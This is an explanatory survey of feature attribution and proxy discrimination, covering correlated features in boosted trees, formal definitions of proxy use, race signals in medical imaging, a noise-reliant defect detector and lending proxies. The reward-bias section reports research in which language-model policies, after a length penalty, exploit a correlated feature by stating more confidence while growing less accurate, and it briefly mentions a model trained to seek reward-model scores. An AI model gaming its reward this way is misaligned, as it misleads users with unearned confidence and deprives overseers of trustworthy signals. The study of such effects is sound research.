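
### How far boosted trees favour one feature

Caraker and colleagues also calculate how unequal the scores can be for gradient-boosted trees. Gradient boosting builds small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. If the first tree uses one of two correlated features, it captures the signal they share. Only a fraction $1 - r^2$ of the other feature's variance is then left for later trees to use, where $r$ is the correlation between the two features.

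The calculation assumes that a feature's score is proportional to the number of times the trees split on it. With $T$ trees, the favoured feature gets $T/(2 - r^2)$ splits and the other gets $(1 - r^2)T/(2 - r^2)$. The ratio between their scores is therefore

$$\frac{1}{1 - r^2}.$$

At a correlation of 0.9, this is $1/(1 - 0.81)$, or about 5.3. With 100 trees, the favoured feature would get about 84 splits and the other about 16, although the two might be equally good predictors.

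The measured ratios are quite different. Caraker and colleagues trained 100 trees on synthetic data with two groups of five correlated features and counted the splits. Depth is the maximum number of successive splits in one tree.

| | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.7 | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1.10 | 1.33 | 1.96 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
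| Depth 1 | 1.28 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| Depth 3 | 1.19 | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Depth 6 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| Depth 10 | 2.23 | 2.25 | 2.28 | 2.49 | 2.62 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the measured ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, so the formula overestimates it by a factor of two to four. At 0.3, the formula's prediction is too low for every tree depth. The overestimate at high correlation arises partly because a single split captures only part of a feature's signal. Replacing $r^2$ with $0.6r^2$ gives a ratio of 1.9 at a correlation of 0.9, close to the result for trees of depth 1. For trees of depth 3, the measured ratio hardly depends on correlation. The researchers describe their formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction, but at a correlation of 0.95 it seems less accurate than that. The impossibility theorem does not depend on the formula.

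Other kinds of model divide the credit differently. Lasso, a linear method that pushes small weights to zero, tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest, so the ratio is infinite. Random forests train their trees independently, and the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows.

### What averaging over models does to a proxy

Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 models with different random seeds and averaging their attribution scores. Features that play interchangeable roles then get roughly equal average scores, so the ranking is stable but no longer orders every pair of features.

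Averaging attributions across models can hide a proxy that an auditor would see in any single model. Suppose the proxy has ten copies, and each of ten training runs puts the proxy's weight on a different one. In every model, one copy scores 0.7 and ranks above $g$, which scores 0.3. Averaged over the ten models, each copy scores 0.07 and $g$ still scores 0.3. The averaged ranking puts $g$ first, although every model relies mainly on the proxy. Averaging is safe only if the auditor also adds up the scores of correlated features.

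The average also describes the training procedure, while an auditor often wants to know about one deployed model. Caraker and colleagues conclude that when features are correlated, SHAP audits for proxy discrimination are provably unreliable because the result may change from one random seed to the next. This instability is a good reason to repeat the audit after retraining, but it does not show that the audit of a particular model was wrong, since the retrained model may actually rely on a different feature.

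### Defining proxy use by what a model computes

These examples suggest that an auditor should look for proxies in what a model computes from its inputs as well as in the inputs themselves. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) treats a model as a program and defines proxy use in terms of intermediate computations, the parts of the program whose results the rest of it uses. The program has proxy use of a protected trait if the result of one of these computations is strongly associated with the trait and also influences the outcome.

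They measure the association between the intermediate result $X$ and the trait $Z$ by

$$d(X,Z) = 1 - \frac{H(X \mid Z) + H(Z \mid X)}{H(X,Z)}.$$

Here $H(X \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains about $X$ once $Z$ is known, and $H(X,Z)$ is the uncertainty about both together. The measure is 1 if $X$ and $Z$ determine each other and 0 if they are independent. Prediction must work in both directions because, with enough data about a person, all the inputs together can predict almost any trait. A definition that required only that the inputs predict the trait would find proxy use in nearly every model.

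Influence is the probability that the outcome changes when the program runs for one random person but the intermediate result is replaced with that of another random person. The auditor sets a threshold for association and another for influence, and a computation that reaches both counts as proxy use.

The ten-copy model shows why it matters which computations count. Suppose the protected trait is the information that the copies carry, and the model's answer is yes when $f$ is above 0.5. Each input is 0 or 1 equally often, and $g$ is independent of the proxy. If the copies are all 1, the mean model's output is at least 0.7 and the answer is yes; if they are all 0, the output is at most 0.3 and the answer is no. Replacing a single copy moves the output by 0.07, which never changes the answer, so each copy has an influence of zero, as does $g$, the input with the highest attribution score.

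The sum of the ten copies is also an intermediate computation, and its association with the trait is 1. Replacing it with another person's value changes the answer half the time, so its influence is 0.5. The definition therefore identifies the proxy that the ranking had put below $g$. It also works for the maximum, an intermediate computation with the same association and influence.

The search finds sums like this one because Datta and colleagues let it regroup terms. A program that adds $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ could equally well add $x_1$ and $x_3$ first, so the search treats $x_1 + x_3$ as a possible proxy even if the program never computes it separately.

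Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, adapt the definition to linear models with a numerical output. A candidate proxy can include any fraction of each term:

$$P = \alpha_1\beta_1X_1 + \dots + \alpha_n\beta_nX_n, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_i \le 1,$$

where $\beta_i$ is the model's weight for input $X_i$. They measure association by the squared correlation between $P$ and the trait, and influence by the variance of $P$ divided by the variance of the output. If $g$ and the proxy are independent and vary equally, the influences in the ten-copy model with the mean are as follows.

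| Candidate | Association with the proxy | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| $g$ | 0 | 0.155 |
| One copy | 1 | 0.008 |
| All ten copies | 1 | 0.845 |

The ten copies together have a hundred times the influence of one, because they vary together and multiplying a quantity by ten multiplies its variance by a hundred. A threshold of 0.05 would miss each copy on its own but detect the group.

Under the same definition, the suppressor is not a proxy for the target, because the noise term has no correlation with the target. The noise term still has an influence of 9 when the target is 1 or −1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 3. (Influence can exceed 1 when terms cancel.)

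Yeom and colleagues also avoid testing every possible group by solving an optimisation problem to find the most influential candidate with a strong enough association. A fast approximate version can establish that a linear model contains no proxy, but it sometimes produces false positives.

### The limits of the definition

The definition covers proxies that do not show in the model's outcomes. Datta and colleagues describe a hypothetical shop that infers from purchases which customers are pregnant and sends them advertisements for baby products. To disguise this, it also sends the advertisements to customers who are not pregnant and never look at them. Receiving an advertisement is then not associated with pregnancy, but the program still contains a computation that predicts pregnancy and affects who receives one.

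An auditor needs to see inside a model to determine whether it uses a proxy as Datta and colleagues define it. They prove that no definition based only on the relation between inputs and outputs can satisfy four natural requirements. One is that a model that uses the trait directly has proxy use, and another is that replacing the trait with a perfect predictor of it should make no difference. The requirements conflict with such a definition because combining a computation with others can cancel it out, leaving no trace in the overall function. Their definition therefore depends on how the program is written, and two programs that always give the same answers can get different verdicts. Repeated queries can show whether the output responds to an input, but not whether the model uses a proxy in this sense.

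In one test, Datta and colleagues trained a decision tree to predict income and searched it for proxies for marital status. A feature describing family relationships was almost a copy of marital status. When they removed that feature and retrained the tree, the new tree combined age, sex and capital losses into a weaker proxy.

Someone must still decide whether a proxy is acceptable. In one test, where alcohol use was the protected trait, a model predicted students' grades using study time, which was associated with alcohol use. Datta and colleagues considered this legitimate because study time is clearly relevant to grades. The auditor also has to name the trait in advance and have data on it, so the method cannot discover a proxy for a trait nobody has thought of.

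The search can also miss proxies. Regrouping handles copies that a program adds together, but the implementation considers only one term at a time. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that it would miss many differently written terms whose influence is weak individually but strong together. Allowing any collection of terms to count as a proxy would close this gap, but the search is already exponential in the size of the program for some models. Their language can express a deep neural network, but the resulting program would be far too large to search.

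## Distributed proxies in real models and ways to find them

A model can get most of its output from a proxy copied into ten inputs, even though each copy ranks below a legitimate input in attribution. In real data, the copies are rarely exact, and the auditor has no list of them. Such a proxy is distributed, meaning that many features share its information and none contains much of it alone. A patient's race in medical images is one of the best-documented examples of a signal this hard to locate.

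### Race in chest X-rays

Neural networks can learn to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, although radiologists widely assume that X-rays do not reveal it. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed this in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a network scores a random member of a group above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On chest X-rays from datasets not used in training, the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.98. Networks for CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of hands and necks also did far better than chance.

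The researchers trained these networks to predict race, and a network trained to detect pneumonia might not use the same signal. The concern that it would comes from earlier research, which found that diagnostic networks wrongly classified Black patients as healthy more often than White patients. Using race as a proxy could lead to such errors. Gichoya and colleagues did not test whether it does, so their experiments don't establish their remark that models "appear to make use of this capability."

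The researchers first looked for a simple explanation in traits that differ between groups. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the diagnoses attached to the X-rays gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65, while the networks that used the images exceeded 0.95. However, a network trained on data with equal rates of disease in each group had an AUC of only 0.75. Disease may therefore matter more than the diagnoses suggest, but balancing the data may also have lowered the AUC by leaving fewer images for training.

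They then tried to locate the signal in the image. Heat maps did not consistently highlight any region. Covering the highlighted regions lowered the AUC, but never below 0.67. The researchers also divided each X-ray into a grid of nine squares. Removing any one square made little difference, and in most cases a single square was almost as predictive as the whole image. This resembles the model that takes the maximum of ten copies, where one copy is enough. Each square still contains thousands of pixels, and the average brightness of the tissue did not predict race.

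Filtering the images by frequency did not isolate the signal either. Low frequencies are the gradual changes in brightness across a picture, and high frequencies are its fine detail. Networks trained on only the low frequencies did well until the images were extremely blurred, and networks trained on only the high frequencies did well on pictures that the team's radiologists could not recognise as X-rays. Prediction was better than chance even with the images reduced to 4 by 4 pixels.

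Training a new network on altered images shows what information the images still contain, but not which part of it the original network used, because a network trained without one source could have learned to use another. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that the signal is redundant, but weaker evidence about how any one network detects it.

### Two heart studies that found a source

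Researchers have had more success explaining how networks predict race from other kinds of images. Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025), in *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, studied networks that outline the chambers of the heart in MRI scans. These networks can be less accurate for a racial group that is rare in their training data. To find out how the groups' scans differed, they trained a separate network to predict race, using scans from 218 Black and 218 White volunteers matched by age and sex. It was right 95.9 percent of the time, compared with 74.2 percent for a network given only experts' outlines of the heart.

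The researchers made heat maps with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to find the areas that matter most in a network's last convolutional layer. The brightest area was in the heart in only 6 percent of the test images. In 42 percent it was elsewhere in the body, such as in the fat under the skin, and in 50 percent it was on imaging artefacts. To check the maps, the researchers trained new networks on edited scans. Accuracy fell to 55.4 percent when they cropped the scans tightly around the heart, but only to 91.3 percent when they blurred the heart and left the rest. Both the heat maps and the tests on edited scans indicated that most of the signal lay outside the heart.

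Body fat is a plausible source. The paper reports that race prediction also fell to 55.4 percent when the researchers matched the volunteers by body-mass index as well as age, which would mean that body composition explains nearly all of the effect. However, the paper gives the same figure for cropped scans, so it may be a mistake.

Lee and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could predict race with about 95 percent accuracy from the internal representations of the networks that outline the heart. They consider this a likely cause of the networks' unequal performance. But the classifier did equally well on all five networks they tested, including those trained only on Black or only on White volunteers. The performance gap between the groups depends on the training mix, so the information about race in the representations cannot explain it alone.

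Ultrasound videos of the heart gave a different result. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, trained a network on 99,909 videos from Stanford and tested it on videos from Cedars-Sinai, a medical centre in Los Angeles. The AUC was 0.85 for sex but only 0.63 to 0.71 for race. The researchers then varied the share of men among White and non-White patients in subsets of the Cedars-Sinai data. With equal shares, the AUC for race was 0.57. When all the White patients were men and all the non-White patients were women, a network could predict race by recognising sex, and the AUC approached 0.84. Changing the age mix had a similar effect. Across these experiments, the AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85.

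This shows that other traits can make a model appear to predict race, but not how much they did so in the original data. Balancing the sexes there lowered the AUC only from 0.59 to 0.57. Medical history is a better candidate, because a list of each patient's other illnesses, without any video, gave an AUC of 0.62. The researchers found these explanations by changing the training data and did not need heat maps. The same explanation does not apply to chest X-rays, where known traits predicted race much worse than the images did.

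### A defect detector that relied on noise

Heat maps can also look mostly right while hiding a distributed proxy. Kauffmann and colleagues found such a case in a detector for manufacturing defects. The detector, D2Neighbors, compares a new picture $x$ with training pictures $u_j$ of products without defects:

$$o(x) = \operatorname{softmin}_j \lVert x-u_j\rVert^2.$$

Softmin is a smooth version of the minimum, so the score is roughly the squared distance to the most similar training pictures. A score above a threshold counts as a defect. The detector had an average F1 score of 0.92 for bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood.

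Layer-wise relevance propagation assigned most of the credit to pixels that showed the defects. It also assigned some to the background, and the pixel maps could not show why, so the researchers divided the same score among frequencies.

The calculation first divides the detector's score among the training pictures, giving most of it to the nearest ones. Let $R_j$ be the share given to training picture $u_j$, and let $d_j = x-u_j$ be the pixel-by-pixel differences between picture $x$ and $u_j$. An ordinary heat map divides $R_j$ among the pixels in proportion to their squared differences.

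The next step describes those differences in another way. Any picture is a weighted sum of fixed patterns $v_k$, ranging from a uniform grey to fine checks. The discrete cosine transform, which also underlies JPEG compression, computes the weights. Because the patterns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other,

$$\sum_k v_kv_k^{\top} = I.$$

Converting a picture into pattern weights and back therefore returns exactly the same picture. The researchers insert this round trip in front of the detector, so every output stays the same, but the calculation now passes through a layer with one number for each frequency. The squared distance is also the same in either description:

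$$\lVert d_j\rVert^2 = \sum_i d_{ji}^2 = \sum_k (v_k^{\top}d_j)^2.$$

The score for frequency $k$ is then

$$R_k = \sum_j \frac{(v_k^{\top}d_j)^2}{\lVert d_j\rVert^2}\,R_j.$$

A made-up example shows why this helps. Suppose a defect adds 5 to four neighbouring pixels in a row of 100, while noise alternates between adding 1 and subtracting 1 along the whole row. The squared distance is 200. The defect pixels score 36 or 16 and the rest score 1 each, so a heat map shows a bright defect on a nearly black background, even though the 96 background pixels together account for 96 of the 200. If one of the patterns is the alternating noise, that pattern alone scores 100 and ranks first by a wide margin.

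In the real detector, the unexplained background contributions came mostly from high frequencies. Kauffmann and colleagues tested this by changing how the program shrank the pictures before inspection. The original method copied single pixels, which preserves fine noise. The new one averaged neighbouring pixels, which removes the noise and gives a better picture. With less noise, the anomaly scores fell, and more defects stayed below the threshold. The share of missed defects rose from 4 to 26 percent, and the detector's F1 score fell to 0.80.

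The way the detector measured distance also mattered. With absolute differences instead of squares, the F1 score fell from 0.93 to 0.74. With fourth powers, it fell only from 0.91 to 0.83. This may be because higher powers give more weight to a few large differences. In the invented row, the background supplies 83 percent of the total with absolute differences, 48 percent with squares and 3 percent with fourth powers. The researchers' remedy was to blur every picture before it reached the detector. The F1 score was then 0.94 with the old resizing method and 0.93 with the new one.

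### When correcting one reward bias creates another

In a reward model, the correlated features may be length, confidence and agreement with the user. Developers usually correct these one at a time. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a policy may then exploit a correlated feature instead of the corrected one.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama using an 8-billion-parameter reward model. In some runs, they subtracted 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. They trained four policies at each setting, for 600 steps each.

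| Measurement | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice questions correct | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia questions correct | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average confidence the policy stated | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended. With the larger penalty, the policies also got many more trivia questions wrong, while their stated confidence rose. That confidence predicted correctness less well, with its AUC falling from 0.72 to 0.65. The policies trained without a penalty were about as accurate and confident as the original model, so reward training alone did not cause the change.

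Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedging, which reward models already tend to score lower. This is plausible, but they did not test whether the policies earned more reward by sounding confident. Confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so the penalty may also have damaged the answers in some other way. The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain too, since the 95 percent interval for trivia accuracy at the larger penalty runs from 29 to 52 percent.

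A simple mathematical case shows how a correction can have such side effects. Developers normally penalise a policy for departing from its original behaviour, and $\beta$ is the strength of that penalty. Suppose that the features of the original policy's answers follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that the reward model gives length a weight of 1. If developers remove the reward for length, the average of feature $j$ after training changes by

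$$\Delta_j = -\frac{\rho_j}{\beta},$$

where $\rho_j$ is the correlation between length and feature $j$ in the original policy's answers. Let $\beta$ be 1, and suppose that length has a correlation of 0.5 with accuracy and −0.5 with confidence. Removing the reward for length then lowers average accuracy by 0.5 and raises average confidence by 0.5.

Benchmarks for reward models use a fixed collection of answers, in which these correlations may be different. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a collection can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the benchmark includes the true reward. An attribution score computed on those answers has the same limitation. Comparing the answers of policies trained before and after the correction is enough to distinguish the outcomes, provided that the auditor measures the true reward and every spurious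 feature that might change. Their definition of substitution covers any change in another spurious feature, including a decrease. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported all of this evidence.

They also compared two corrections for length on five reward models, each of which picked the best of 64 answers to a prompt. One correction fits a curve to reward and length over all the answers and subtracts it from the reward. The other, an earlier method by Fein and colleagues, removes a direction for length from the reward model's activations. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, subtracting the curve reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But the reward models only compare answers to the same prompt, and among those answers the average correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116. Three of the reward models switched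 from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones.

Removing the internal direction reduced the correlation within prompts to about 0.035. In length-adjusted comparisons, the answers chosen after this correction beat the original choices more than half the time for four of the five reward models, and 46.2 percent of the time for the fifth. The answers chosen after the curve correction did significantly better than the original choices for two reward models and significantly worse for two. Fein and Lamparth helped design the method that did better, and the team used a standard setting for the curve instead of tuning it to each reward model.

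### Proxies in lending data

US lenders cannot legally use traits such as race or sex to decide who gets a loan, so they look for features that could stand in for those traits. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that a single feature, such as a name, can reveal a protected trait, and so can a combination of features, such as a person's browsing history.

Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a test for single features. Sharma, who works at the lending company Upstart, divides a feature's values into regions and finds the region where members of a group are most concentrated. If $\pi$ is the group's share of the whole population, the test flags the feature when the group's share of some region reaches

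$$T = \frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi}.$$

The analyst chooses $B$, which is how many times more likely than other people group members must be to fall in that region. With public census data from California, Sharma tested education as a proxy for belonging to the category "some other race", which covered 11.7 percent of people. For $B = 3$, the threshold for the group's share of the region is 28 percent. Among people without a high-school diploma, the lower end of the confidence interval for that share was at least 29 percent, so the test flagged education. Removing education from a model that predicts high income lowered its AUC from 0.896 to 0.887.

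Sharma also tried altering the education feature instead of removing it. A second model learned to adjust each person's education value using the other features, so that no region gave too much evidence about the group. This reduced the strongest evidence from about 3.2 to 1.4 on the scale of $B$ and kept roughly three-quarters of the accuracy that education had added.

Testing one feature at a time can miss a distributed proxy completely. Suppose applicants answer two yes-or-no questions, and they belong to a group exactly when their answers match. If people answer yes or no equally often and independently, neither answer alone helps predict membership, but the two together determine it. The correction in Sharma's method relies on other features that jointly indicate the group. Those features stay in the lending model, which could still use them to infer membership. Testing how much a feature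 reveals about the group also doesn't establish whether the model uses that feature.

### What each remedy requires the analyst to suspect

Group attribution gives one score to a set of features treated as a unit. Lee and colleagues' results allow a rough example with two groups, the heart and its surroundings. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, the heart alone gave 55.4 percent, the surroundings alone 91.3 percent, and the whole scan 95.9 percent. The Shapley value of the surroundings, in percentage points of accuracy, is

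$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(91.3-50)+(95.9-55.4)\big] = 40.9.$$

The heart's value is 5.0, so the surroundings account for 89 percent of the accuracy above chance. These values divide up the information in the scans, because the researchers trained a new network for each version. Two groups were enough because the analysts already suspected that the boundary of the heart mattered. Dividing the chest X-rays into nine equal squares did not help, because almost any square could replace the rest. Group attribution therefore needs the least guesswork when anatomy or other outside knowledge defines the groups.

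Changing coordinates requires investigators to guess which kind of description might reveal a proxy. Kauffmann and colleagues had to think of describing the picture by frequency, but they did not have to know which frequencies the defect detector used. The method is easy to try because it leaves the model unchanged, and it works well when a proxy that covers many pixels fits into a few of the new coordinates. For example, most pixel heat maps handled overall lightness badly when researchers planted it as a proxy, but it is a single coordinate in a frequency description, although the choice of baseline would still matter. The right coordinates may not be obvious, however. In chest X-rays, the signal for race was present at both low and high frequencies, so a frequency chart might be as uninformative as a heat map.

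Internal features can help if the model combines the scattered information. A reward model may detect length from thousands of different tokens and still represent it along one direction, which would explain why removing that direction worked better than fitting a curve to the outputs. The researchers needed pairs of long and short answers to find the direction, so they had to suspect length first. Sparse autoencoders can find candidate features without a suspected proxy, but the analyst must still recognise the proxy among them, and a method such as IR³ may miss a proxy that is thinly spread. The feature an analyst finds may also be only one of several routes to the output, as with the chocolate habit in the model trained to seek high scores from reward models.

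Removing a whole group of features and retraining is the most direct remedy, but the analyst has to suspect every feature in the group, because the retrained model can rely on any that remain. When Lee and colleagues trained new networks to outline hearts in cropped scans, the accuracy gap between Black and White volunteers shrank but remained significant. Every crop had to be large enough for the biggest heart, so some of the surroundings were still visible.

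Removing features can also reduce accuracy without making a model fairer. *Assessing Fairness in Classification Parity of Machine Learning Models in Healthcare* (2021) took models trained on thyroid data and removed any of their five most important features that were strongly correlated with gender or age. The retrained models performed worse overall, and the differences between groups did not shrink. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021) gives a theoretical reason why removal may increase disparities when a person makes the final decision. If that person holds mistaken beliefs about a group, predictions that contain less information about the real differences between groups do less to correct those beliefs.
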